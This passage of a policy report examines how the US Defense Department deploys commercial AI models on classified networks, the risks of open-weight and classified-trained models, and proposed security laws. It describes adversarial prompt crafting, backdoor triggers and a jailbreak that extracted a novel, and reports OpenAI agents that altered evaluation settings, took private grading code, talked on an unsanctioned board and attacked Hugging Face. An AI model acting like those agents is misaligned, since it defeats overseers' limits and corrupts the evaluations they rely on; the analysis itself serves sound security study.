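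In xAI's case, it is difficult to tell which company has which obligations to the department. AIQ Phase LLC signed the July 2025 prototype agreement, the May 2026 announcement named SpaceX, and an August article called the product "Starshield AI's Grok." Starshield is SpaceX's brand for government satellite services. The different names may reflect a harmless reorganization, but facility clearances and contract duties attach to particular legal entities. If one entity holds the clearance and another trains Grok, the department would need the contract to link the two.

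In their letters, the senators asked xAI about some of these gaps. They wanted to know which models it had supplied, in which computing environments and at what classification levels, and what testing, auditing and performance monitoring it guaranteed. They requested answers by April 3 and offered to receive sensitive ones by classified courier. xAI is not known to have replied publicly, though a classified reply would not be public.

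The senators asked mainly about surveillance, weapons and oversight after delivery. They did not ask how the companies protected their commercial weights or who could tamper with a model during training.

Outsiders also have fewer ways to look up contract terms. The Trump administration began phasing out anonymous access to the government's main procurement database, which had been the primary public source on military AI contracts, according to Poulson.

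### Open-weight models on secret networks

Michael described open-source AI as a new effort at the department. "Open-weight" is the more precise term for security purposes, because a developer may publish a model's weights without publishing its training data. Nvidia, best known for its chips, also publishes the weights of its Nemotron models.

Weights that are already public don't need protection from theft. The department can download the file, compare its checksum with the published one, and install it on an isolated network without needing anything further from the developer. It can keep that version for years or fine-tune it to remove unwanted refusals. This independence is appealing after the dispute with Anthropic, because a supplier that changed its mind could not take back a public model.

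The drawback is that an adversary has the same model. Suppose the military uses an open-weight model to summarize captured documents. An adversary could run a copy on its own computers and search for a passage that makes the model leave a certain missile site out of its summary. It could try ten million wordings without a developer noticing and closing its account. It could also use the weights to calculate which changes to the text push the model most strongly toward the wrong answer. The adversary would then plant the passage in papers it expects American forces to find. Isolating the secret network would not help, because the department's own analysts would carry the papers' contents onto it.

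A thief who had stolen the weights of a closed model could rehearse an attack in the same way. The security of a developer's commercial copy therefore affects the classified system, even if the thief never gains access to that system. The department could make such an attack less reliable by fine-tuning its own copy, because a passage that works on the original may not work on the altered version. It could also give the same document to two unrelated models and have an analyst look into any disagreement.

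An open-weight model could still have been sabotaged during training. Many independent researchers can test it, which improves the chance that somebody finds a hidden flaw. But they can't identify a trigger by inspecting the weights, and they can't check for poisoned examples without the training data. An open model from a developer with careless training security could therefore be a worse choice than a closed model from a careful one.

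### GenAI.mil, the unclassified portal

GenAI.mil, which press coverage often mentions alongside the classified deployments, is a separate service for unclassified work and operates at IL5. The department launched it in December 2025 with Google's Gemini for Government, intending it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The department says 1.3 million people had used it by May.

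OpenAI's product took longer to arrive. In June, Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, reported a planned early July launch, which the department missed by nearly two months. ChatGPT joined the portal on August 31 after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. Grok joined the same day. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, described ChatGPT Mil as a familiar commercial experience adapted for the military. Users could chat with it, upload files and build custom versions for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms.

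OpenAI therefore had models on classified systems before its chatbot was available on GenAI.mil, the department's main unclassified portal. Claude had become available in a similar order. A classified deployment can serve a limited group through one contractor's existing software, while GenAI.mil had to support a huge workforce.

The portal is also more limited than the figures suggest. The department claimed that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months, but an official told Vincent in September that he couldn't build agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to his inbox. He probably meant programs that act across several systems, while the department may have been counting simpler assistants inside the portal. He said that work that took him four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with his own paid Claude subscription. Such frustration is a security risk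 because employees are tempted to take work to commercial services not approved to hold CUI.

### Replacing Claude

The department formally ordered the removal of Anthropic's products on March 6. Its components had to act "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at most, according to a summary of the appeals court's opinion in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The deadline was therefore September 2.

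Some parts of the military moved quickly to rule out Claude. On March 20, Colonel Arlon Smith of the Marine Corps told Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, that the Marines would not use Claude in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and targeting. Other parts of the military had begun the year deeply dependent on Claude. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that, despite Hegseth's ban, U.S. Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with the California court's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks a model after it has been delivered.

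Replacing Claude in Maven involved more than swapping the weights. Maven relied on prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software, a person familiar with the matter said in a report carried by WDEZ. A prompt that works with one model can fail with another. If a workflow calls for map coordinates in a set format and the new model adds a sentence of explanation, the next program may reject or misread the result. Someone has to find and retest each of these steps. Pentagon programmers also used Claude Code in their own work and disliked losing it, and some staff were "slow-rolling" the change.

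Michael told reporters on September 10 that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic, including all the Maven work, which had moved "months ago", and that the department would finish by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department had thus missed its own 180-day deadline, though not by much for a change of this size. The 90% figure is an estimate by Michael, who had pressed for the removal, and he didn't explain whether he was counting systems, users or tasks.

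He praised the replacements, saying that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. These were impressions from an interested party, and newer models would be expected to beat an older one.

Moving the work also doesn't delete the old weights. The host has to erase them from its servers and backups, and must keep protecting the disks until it has cleared them of classified traces. Michael's remarks covered moving users and tasks, but not destroying copies of the weights. Anthropic would have reason to care, because a forgotten backup of Claude could remain on a contractor's system long after people stopped using it.

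If Michael's schedule held, by the start of December the department had replaced Claude in its classified work with models from at least OpenAI and xAI. As of November 20, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear Anthropic's case, although Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would. A victory for Anthropic would lift the exclusion but would not require the department to reinstall Claude.

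### Intelligence agencies

OpenAI's agreement does not cover all of the Defense Department. In its March 2 update, the company said the department had affirmed that defense intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use OpenAI's services, and that any services to them "would require a new agreement." The contract language quoted in the update does not include this exclusion, so it is unclear whether it is binding or only an assurance.

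OpenAI also did not explain whether the exclusion stops an NSA analyst from using its models through Microsoft's older service, which was already authorized to offer them at every classification level. The exclusion most likely covers only what OpenAI supplies under its own agreement. If so, OpenAI's filters and cleared engineers safeguard only the use of its models under that agreement, and other controls govern their use through Microsoft.

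The NSA wanted to use an Anthropic model that its parent department had banned. It was testing Claude Mythos Preview, which has advanced cyber abilities, on classified networks as late as April, according to Value the Markets' *Pentagon Moves to Replace Anthropic’s Claude Amid Rising Tensions*. That investment site is a weak source for the detail about classified networks, but other news outlets also reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos.

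Michael said on May 1 that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called Mythos "a separate national security moment." The distinction has some logic, because an agency that tests a model in isolation to learn what it can do to other people's networks depends on it much less than a command that uses it to plan operations. If the model failed or refused, it would only delay the test briefly. The distinction becomes harder to maintain if the agency starts using the model for daily work.

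The rest of the administration was less consistent. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), Trump said in April that Anthropic was "shaping up," and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick indicated in early September that the company and the president were "in tune." Michael promptly reaffirmed the blacklist, Curi reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (2026).

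The court rulings affected the intelligence agencies differently. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so the designation that the appeals court upheld applies to its systems. The CIA is outside the department, and the California ruling blocked Trump's wider ban. A CIA analyst could therefore lawfully use a model that the Defense Department treats as a security risk, even when the CIA and NSA share the intelligence it helps produce.

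## 2026: plans to train models on classified data

In early 2026, the models on classified networks could read secret documents but were not trained on them. In March, MIT Technology Review reported that the Defense Department was discussing plans for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. According to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, its sources were an unnamed defense official and two people familiar with how such operations work. The department did not comment.

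### The March plan

According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in a data center accredited for classified government projects, using a copy of the commercial model. The department would continue to own the data, and company employees could see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The department would start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to test how well the trained models performed.

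According to The Decoder, earlier training contracts had covered only older computer vision models and commercially available data. In 2025, Anthropic planned to fine-tune prototypes on Defense Department data but did not say that any of it was classified. In *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Engadget expected OpenAI and xAI to take part because both had recently signed agreements with the department.

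The department is not publicly known to have begun this training. Its May announcement of eight agreements covered deploying AI on classified networks, and Emil Michael's remarks in September concerned moving work from one supplier to another. Vincent called the models on GenAI.mil "government-tuned", but that portal is unclassified, so the description is not evidence of training on classified data.

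Suitable data centers may become available. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and the defense contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centers for intelligence and defense customers, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). The project has no known connection to the March plan. The department could have started training without announcing it, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that it hasn't.

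### Reading a document and learning from it

When an analyst asks a model to summarize a Secret report on a radar site, the model's weights do not change. The report may remain in saved conversations and logs, but the agency can delete those.

If the agency trains the model on the same report, the weights change, and deleting the report later does not reverse those changes. Another analyst, who has never had permission to read the report, could then ask about radars and get an answer that draws on it.

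A model's weights don't store each report separately, so software can't check a user's permissions for each one, as a database can when someone opens a file. If an agency had to remove one report completely, the reliable method would be to retrain the model from its starting weights without that report.

The defense official expected training to make models more accurate at certain tasks. Engadget's example is a situation that resembles a past event the public never learned about. A model could also learn patterns from many thousands of assessments, far more than an analyst could put in a prompt.

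### Recovering training data from weights

A model has memorized a passage if its weights store the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that researchers normally want a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, before they claim extraction, because a shorter match could be a coincidence. This is a sensible standard for copyright research, but many secrets are much shorter, such as an informant's name, which might be two words.

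Commercial models can reproduce passages far longer than 37 words. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening words of well-known books and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. In most of the experiments on eleven copyrighted books, the models reproduced 10% or less of the book. These percentages don't reliably predict how much classified text would leak, because famous novels probably appear many times in training data, while an intelligence report might appear only once.

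An experiment by OpenAI researchers is more relevant to short secrets. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to sort bank customers' questions by subject. They planted copies of 64 made-up records among the 10,003 training examples. Each record had a customer name and a random four-digit code, and the model had to include both in its answer.

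In some runs the code also appeared in the customer's question, so the model could copy it. In others the researchers blacked it out, so the model could get the code right only by learning which code went with which record.

After training, the researchers hid the code from the model in every case and used the model's probabilities to rank all 10,000 possible codes. They measured memorization as "exposure", which is log₂(10,000) − log₂(*r*) for a true code at rank *r*. A true code ranked first scores 13.29, and the median score would be about 1 if the model had learned nothing about the codes. The table converts the median scores to approximate ranks.

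| Code in the training question | Times each record appeared | Other conditions | Median exposure | Approximate rank of the true code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 64 | | Below 1.2 | Below 4,350th |
| Blacked out | 16 | | 13.29 | 1st |
| Blacked out | 8 | All in the first fifth of training | 3.68 | 780th |
| Blacked out | 8 | All in the last fifth of training | 13.29 | 1st |
| Blacked out | 4 | No records repeated more often | 3.36 | 970th |
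| Blacked out | 4 | Alongside records repeated more often | 13.29 | 1st |

Even if the code ranks first, the model may not write it out when asked. But anyone who has the weights can calculate the same ranking without asking the model to reveal anything. The model also learned its task despite the memorization, with its accuracy at sorting questions rising from 56% to more than 91%. An agency could therefore be pleased with a model that had also memorized secrets.

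The difference between copying and remembering matters for the Pentagon's plan. If a training example includes a Secret report and asks for a summary, the model can copy the facts from the report. If the example asks which brigade operates a certain radar but doesn't include the report, the model has to store the answer in its weights. The experiment suggests that the second kind of example is much riskier, but an agency would naturally choose it if it wants a model to know things analysts haven't put in the prompt.

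The same pattern appeared in models that process images, which is relevant because the department wants to begin with satellite pictures. When Schwarzschild and colleagues hid a longer code from the training screenshots, one such model ranked it first among 20,000 candidates after four appearances. They found almost no sign of memorization after 128 appearances when the code was visible.

The secrets were artificial, and the researchers tested only one type of fine-tuning. They warn against treating low exposure as a general guarantee of privacy. The department could plant invented secrets in its own unclassified trial and try to recover them, but a good result would not prove that classified data would be safe from recovery. The last four rows of the table show how much the outcome can change with the timing of the records and the other records around them.

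### Classification of the trained weights

Under Executive Order 13526, a summary of a Secret report is also Secret. This rule, called derivative classification, also covers classified information generated in a new form. Weights that can reproduce a Secret report contain that report in a new form, so the agency would have to treat them as at least Secret. If the training data included one Top Secret report among 50,000 Secret ones, the agency would have to treat the whole file of weights as Top Secret, because nobody could separately mark the weights that the report affected.

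The case for classifying weights is weaker when they show no sign of memorization. A model might have learned only the usual layout of an intelligence report, which need not be secret. But somebody would have to establish that the weights contained nothing more, and Schwarzschild and colleagues note that when one attempt to recover a code fails, other prompts may still succeed. A cautious official would therefore keep the weights classified at the level of the most sensitive training data.

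This conclusion is an inference from the rules on derived information. Neither the executive order nor NISPOM mentions model weights, and no known public guidance explains how to classify weights trained on classified data. The government could adopt a different rule, such as allowing a lower marking for weights that pass specified tests. The inference is still strong, because the definition of derivative classification covers new forms of the information and does not require them to be human-readable.

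The ownership condition, which keeps identical commercial and delivered copies of a model unclassified, would not prevent a model trained on classified data from being classified. The secrets in that data already belong to the government and are classified, and training would not change that. The developer might still own the model's underlying technology, so it could hold property rights in a file that most of its employees could not legally open.

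The developer could not move the trained weights to its commercial servers. It also could not train a commercial model on the classified model's answers, because the answers might contain secrets too. General lessons, such as which training settings worked best, might be suitable for release after a review.

The restrictions would cover the final model and also the copies of the weights that developers usually save during training so they can restart after a failure. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up a terabyte, so 20 copies would add 20 terabytes of classified files. The data center would have to protect these files, along with any training logs that revealed secrets, until it destroyed them.

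Training an adapter instead of changing the commercial weights could reduce the problem. The adapter would hold what the model learned from the classified data, and would be much easier to store and destroy than a complete model. But when the developer released a better model, the agency would normally have to train a new adapter or keep using the old model.

### Users with different access

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that under the March plan, a model used across the whole department could give people information above their clearance level, according to Engadget. Keeping the trained model on a classified network would not stop such disclosures to people on that network.

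*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes letting people use a fine-tuned model only if they have permission to see every sensitive document in its training data. This is safe because even a model that repeated all its training data would show users no sensitive documents they were not already allowed to see.

For intelligence work, however, the rule could leave a model with very few users. Suppose 1,000 analysts have access to one compartment, 400 of them also have access to a second, and only 50 of those have access to a third. Only those 50 could use a model trained on all three compartments, and the need-to-know rule could shrink the group further. Training on more compartments might improve the model while reducing the number of people who could use it.

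An agency could instead train a separate adapter for each body of information. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes AdapterSwap, which links each access level to its own adapter and selects the ones that match the user's access when someone uses the model. An analyst with access to two compartments would get only the adapters for those two.

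Separate adapters take a lot of maintenance, as *Permit* (2026) points out, and the work grows with the number of roles and permission levels. Ten compartments would need only ten adapters if the agency could combine the adapters freely. But ten adapters have 1,023 possible combinations of one or more, and the agency would have to check that the combinations its analysts used still gave reliable answers.

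Training one model to refuse questions from people without permission would be simpler, but it provides weaker protection. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers cannot cleanly separate a model's restricted knowledge from its general abilities. The classified information therefore stays in the weights, and the agency has to rely on the model to withhold it. Refusals are not reliable enough for this. When Ahmed and colleagues got past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reproduced 95.8% of a Harry Potter novel.

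For many tasks, the safest choice would be to keep the facts out of the model's weights. The agency could train the model to interpret intelligence reports, using examples that include the relevant report, and store the reports in a database. When an analyst asked a question, the software would retrieve only the documents that person had permission to read. The model might miss patterns it could have learned from the whole archive, but the agency could withdraw a report or change someone's access without retraining the model.

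### The commercial starting weights

Training a model on classified data would bring the trained copy under classification rules, but the starting weights would remain on the developer's commercial servers. Because those weights would contain no classified data, the agency would have no new reason to classify them. It would also have no new reason to classify the training methods, which the developer would have worked out earlier with mostly uncleared staff.

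As with Claude Gov, a foreign intelligence service that stole the starting weights would not get what the extra training added, but it could train the stolen weights on its own secret reports.

Tampering with the starting weights before the government received its copy could also endanger the classified training data. In principle, it could make the model memorize more of that data, or repeat it when a user typed a particular phrase. The accredited data center would keep outsiders away from the trained model, but an insider who knew the phrase could use it to extract text from documents beyond their clearance.

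## 2026: attempts to extend defense security rules to commercial weights

The developers decide for themselves how to protect the commercial weights behind their classified products. In December 2025 Congress told the Defense Department to write security requirements for the AI it buys, and the law's definitions are broad enough to include those weights. A year later, no requirement under that law was publicly known to be in force.

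### The developers' own commitments

All four developers have published policies that call for stronger security for more dangerous models. The policies differ mainly in which thieves they aim to stop. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, gave the industry a common scale of five security levels. The lowest level should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable governments even when the theft is a top priority for them.

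| Developer and policy | Commitment on theft of weights | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | For its more dangerous models, protection against most criminals and corporate spies, but not against governments that target the company specifically | Its own responsible scaling officer and board, with outside reviews of procedure |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Stronger controls for models it rates "High", and stronger still for "Critical" | An internal advisory group and a board committee; outside audits are among the suggested controls |
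| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A recommended security level for each dangerous capability | Google's own review bodies |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Enough security to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a government | xAI |

In their policies, neither Anthropic nor xAI promised to prevent theft by a foreign intelligence service that had specifically targeted the company, which is the kind of theft a defense department worries about most. They were candid not to promise this, since RAND thought its highest security level was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

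A company can also revise its own policy. In May 2025, days before releasing a model that required its higher security standard, Anthropic narrowed that standard to exclude threats from certain insiders with access to systems that process the weights. In February 2026, it replaced the whole policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do together. The other policies may also have changed since the dates in the table.

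These commitments are no longer entirely voluntary. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a safety framework and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (Mills 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights, and the state can sue a company that doesn't follow its own framework. But the company still chooses the level of protection, and it has to report a theft of weights only if someone is killed or injured as a result. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that includes outside audits, but its first requirements take effect in January 2027.

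### OpenAI's research computers in July 2026

On July 19, 2026, five of OpenAI's AI agents ran commands on the company's research computers. They built on the work of other agents, changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

That month OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

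In this episode, software inside a leading developer's research environment got past limits the company had set and altered a process the company uses to judge its models. The episode involved grading code, not weights, and is not evidence that anyone stole a model. But an intruder who could change evaluation settings might hide the effects of a poisoned training run from the developer's own testers, and the flaw could then reach a classified network with the next update.

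Classified security would have prevented only part of this. The outside attack could not have happened from an air-gapped network, which has no route to Hugging Face. But the agents that ran commands on OpenAI's research computers stayed within the company. Isolation from the internet does little against software that is already inside, and the clearance process does not vet agents.

Representative Suhas Subramanyam responded by seeking to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate advanced AI (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

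### What Section 1513 requires

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025, is the most direct attempt so far to bring AI developers' security under defense rules. It requires the Secretary of Defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for AI, and then make contractors follow it.

AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) defines the covered technology broadly, as any AI system "acquired by the Department of Defense" and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying that system. These components include source code, model weights, training data, details of the methods used to build the system, and the software that tests whether it is trustworthy. The grading code that OpenAI's agents retrieved might count as testing software if it helped to evaluate a model the department had bought.

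A company is bound if it has "a contract or other agreement" with the department under which it develops, deploys, stores or hosts this technology. The phrase "other agreement" covers the 2025 prototype agreements.

The framework must deal with theft, accidental exposure, tampering, poisoned data and counterfeit parts. It must also cover insider threats, but only risks "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", which leaves out the developer's own researchers. The secretary could still include them under the more general duty to cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

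Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. The most capable models come first. The strictest tier must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government's term for computers used for intelligence, weapons, military command or classified information. Congress therefore foresaw that a contractor might have to guard an unclassified model about as well as the government guards secrets.

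The secretary must amend DFARS, the department's procurement rules, "or take other similar action" to make contractors follow the framework. The second option may matter more for AI developers, because a DFARS amendment alone would not bind companies with other transaction agreements.

As far as feasible, the secretary must also build the framework onto existing programs such as CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification scheme. Extending CMMC to a developer's own weights would mean defining a new kind of protected information and adding controls against sabotage as well as leaks.

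### Whether it reaches the commercial copy

If the department licenses a model and a contractor installs it on a Secret network, Section 1513 clearly covers that copy. It is less clear whether the section also covers the copy of the same model that the developer serves to the public from a commercial data center.

The definition suggests that the framework covers more than delivered files. It includes the weights of an acquired system without distinguishing between copies, and it includes training data and source code, which normally stay with the developer. If the framework applied only to delivered files, most of that list would have no effect. The framework must also address data poisoning, which happens during training, before there is anything to deliver.

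Other phrases suggest narrower coverage. The framework is supposed to cover the security of AI systems "of the Department of Defense" and to reduce risks to the department from using them. A developer is bound only if it develops, stores or hosts AI *under* its agreement with the department. A developer that trained a model with private money and then sold a license could argue that it had developed nothing under the agreement. Any requirements must also be "narrowly tailored" where practicable.

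The most plausible reading is that Congress allowed the secretary to apply the security rules to the commercial copy but did not clearly require it. The table shows how that reading would apply to some likely cases.

| Case | Likely position under Section 1513 |
|---|---|
| A delivered copy on a contractor's classified network | Covered |
| The commercial copy of the same model | Within the definition of the technology, but the secretary could leave it out |
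| The training data and code for that model | The same |
| A newer model the department has not bought | Outside until the department acquires it, apart from code and methods it shares with an acquired model |
| A model that a parent company trains and a subsidiary sells | The technology is covered, but the parent may not be bound because it signed nothing |
| A model sold only to the public or to civilian agencies | Outside |

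The gap for newer models is the most serious of these because sabotage during training would happen before the sale. The department could close much of this gap by requiring developers to show, before it buys a model, that they met the standard throughout training. Closing the gap for parent companies would require a contract term covering them, since OpenAI and Google both signed their 2025 agreements through subsidiaries.

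### Status in December 2026

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) pointed out. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the department's progress update to Congress was due. As far as is publicly known, the department has not issued the framework or proposed a rule based on it. New procurement regulations can take two to four years or longer, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FY 2026 NDAA*, so the lack of a rule after one year does not by itself show that the department has ignored the law.

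There are other reasons to doubt that it will move fast. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrasted Section 1513 with the AI strategy memo that Defense Secretary Hegseth issued three weeks after the act became law. In the memo, Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Section 1513 requires the secretary to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security benefits, so an official who agreed with the memo could produce a very light framework without breaking the law. Basumallik and colleagues therefore want Congress to check that the secretary weighs the two rigorously.

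The certification scheme that Congress wanted to build on has also stalled. In July 2026 the department suspended the second phase of CMMC after complaints about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, 2026). That phase was due to start on November 10 and would have made outside assessments much more common. Companies still have to assess themselves under the first phase (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026).

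Contractors' trouble in meeting the existing standards was probably part of the reason for the halt, according to Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps*. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argued against loosening those standards. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). An AI supplement is unlikely to appear before the changes to the program are finished.

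Section 1512 of the same act concerns the department's own security. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), it required a department-wide AI cybersecurity policy by mid-June 2026. The policy must cover threats such as malicious code hidden in a model file and "model extraction", in which an attacker reconstructs a model by asking it many questions. A report to the Armed Services committees, due on August 31, was to identify gaps in the department's defenses and any new legal powers the department needed. The department could therefore have used the report to request authority over commercial weights. The act does not require a public version, and none is known to have appeared.

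### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The next year's bill, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, reuses the section numbers 1512 and 1513 for other subjects. In the May 2026 subcommittee text, Section 1512 would create a framework for rapidly deploying AI models. Section 1501 would set up a program for tracking AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but only for systems "within the Department of Defense", so it probably wouldn't cover a theft from a developer's commercial servers.

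Representative Pat Harrigan proposed a measure that would go much further. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would direct the department's AI office to plan how to protect the weights of advanced models, and the key insights behind them, from hostile governments. The office would consider borrowing from the Energy Department's handling of nuclear Restricted Data. It would also assess whether the department should run its own highly secure project to build advanced AI. The amendment calls only for planning and study and would not bind developers. The House is not publicly known to have adopted it.

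Another part of the bill could affect delivered copies. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), both chambers' versions would presume that the government has broad rights in everything a contractor delivers. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to justify them with "clear and convincing evidence." If this applied to model files, the department might be able to share a developer's weights with other contractors, and the weights could then be stolen from any of them. A developer could respond by selling access to the model instead of delivering the files.

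The Senate had made less progress than the House. Its leaders withdrew a motion to take up their version on July 23, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate still had only its committee's text. Congress was still considering additions on December 3, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

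### Bills that would require reporting

Two Senate bills would have developers tell the department about their security without prescribing what it must be. Neither has become law.

The first attempt was the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June. It would add an incident-reporting clause to the department's new and existing contracts with frontier developers. The clause would cover any model the contractor "developed, trained, fine-tuned, hosted, or provided", so it would apply to commercial weights much more clearly than Section 1513 does.

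In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the second, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would apply to AI contractors with deals worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). They would have to disclose who has access to their weights and training, and certify every 90 days that this information was still accurate. The threshold needs a careful definition because the bill might not cover the July 2025 agreements if officials counted committed money. Each agreement had a ceiling of $200 million but an initial commitment of about $2 million.

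| | Existing clause on CUI | June 2026 bill | October 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a theft of commercial weights trigger a report? | Only if CUI was also affected | Yes | Yes, for large contractors |
| Time to report a theft | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time to report a serious flaw or worrying behavior | No separate duty | 7 days | 7 days |
| Regular disclosure of who can access the weights | No | No | Yes |
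| Security measures | The 110 NIST requirements, on systems with CUI | None in the reporting section | Voluntary guidance |

The July episode at OpenAI would probably have been reportable under the June bill, which lists unauthorized changes to "evaluation pipelines" among the incidents companies must report within 72 hours. The department would then have had seven days to notify the Armed Services committees.

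Reporting costs much less than rebuilding a data center, and it would give the department information it lacks. But a company can report only the thefts it detects, and the most skilled thieves leave few signs. A foreign intelligence service could also use the lists of who has access to find people to recruit, so the department would have to protect those lists carefully.

### The case for cleared-contractor rules

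Some people want frontier developers to work much as companies that build secret weapons do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) for air-gapped data centers, security clearances and research in SCIFs. The *War on the Rocks* essay calling for military-grade security proposed something similar, and Harrigan's amendment would have the department study parts of the idea.

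The best argument for extending the rules is the risk from insiders. A foreign intelligence service can bribe, threaten or plant an employee, and a private company has few lawful ways to find out. The government can compare an applicant's history with intelligence records, require reports of foreign contacts, inspect the workplace, and share classified warnings with cleared staff. A company whose security team has no clearances may never learn that a particular spy service is targeting it.

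None of this would require the government to classify the weights. A contract could require government vetting for everyone who can copy or change the weights of a model the department uses. Agencies already run background checks on contractors' staff who do sensitive unclassified work. Such a requirement would be a much smaller step than moving the whole company into SCIFs, and it is the most practical version of this position.

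### The case for a separate standard

Section 1513 takes a middle course. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists it among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. Crowell & Moring expected the resulting contract terms to influence AI security well beyond defense. RAND's report supplies much of the technical basis because it grades levels of protection by the attackers each level must stop.

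Supporters can point out that model weights differ from most secrets because thousands of employees may need to use a model, but hardly anyone needs to take a complete copy. A standard could therefore focus on the few ways a terabyte of data could leave the servers. It might require two-person approval for any export, a limit on how fast data can flow out, and encryption of the weights except inside protected chips. To guard against sabotage, it could require signed records of what went into each training run.

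Rules written for secret documents deal in large part with marking, storing and destroying papers. A developer could follow all of them, and an intruder could still copy its weights over the network.

The weakness of Section 1513 is that it could take years to reach contractors. Congress called for CMMC in the fiscal 2020 defense act, and the program only began to take effect in late 2025. If Section 1513 took as long, contractors would face its first requirements around the end of 2031. A standard that named particular tools would be out of date before then, so the framework would do better to specify which attacks a company must withstand and have outsiders attempt them.

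### The case for voluntary protection

The Trump administration has mostly preferred cooperation to legal requirements. Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary testing of powerful models in June 2026, expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Mills. Hegseth gives the military reason in his memo, which is that a military that adopts AI slowly may lose to an opponent that adopts it faster.

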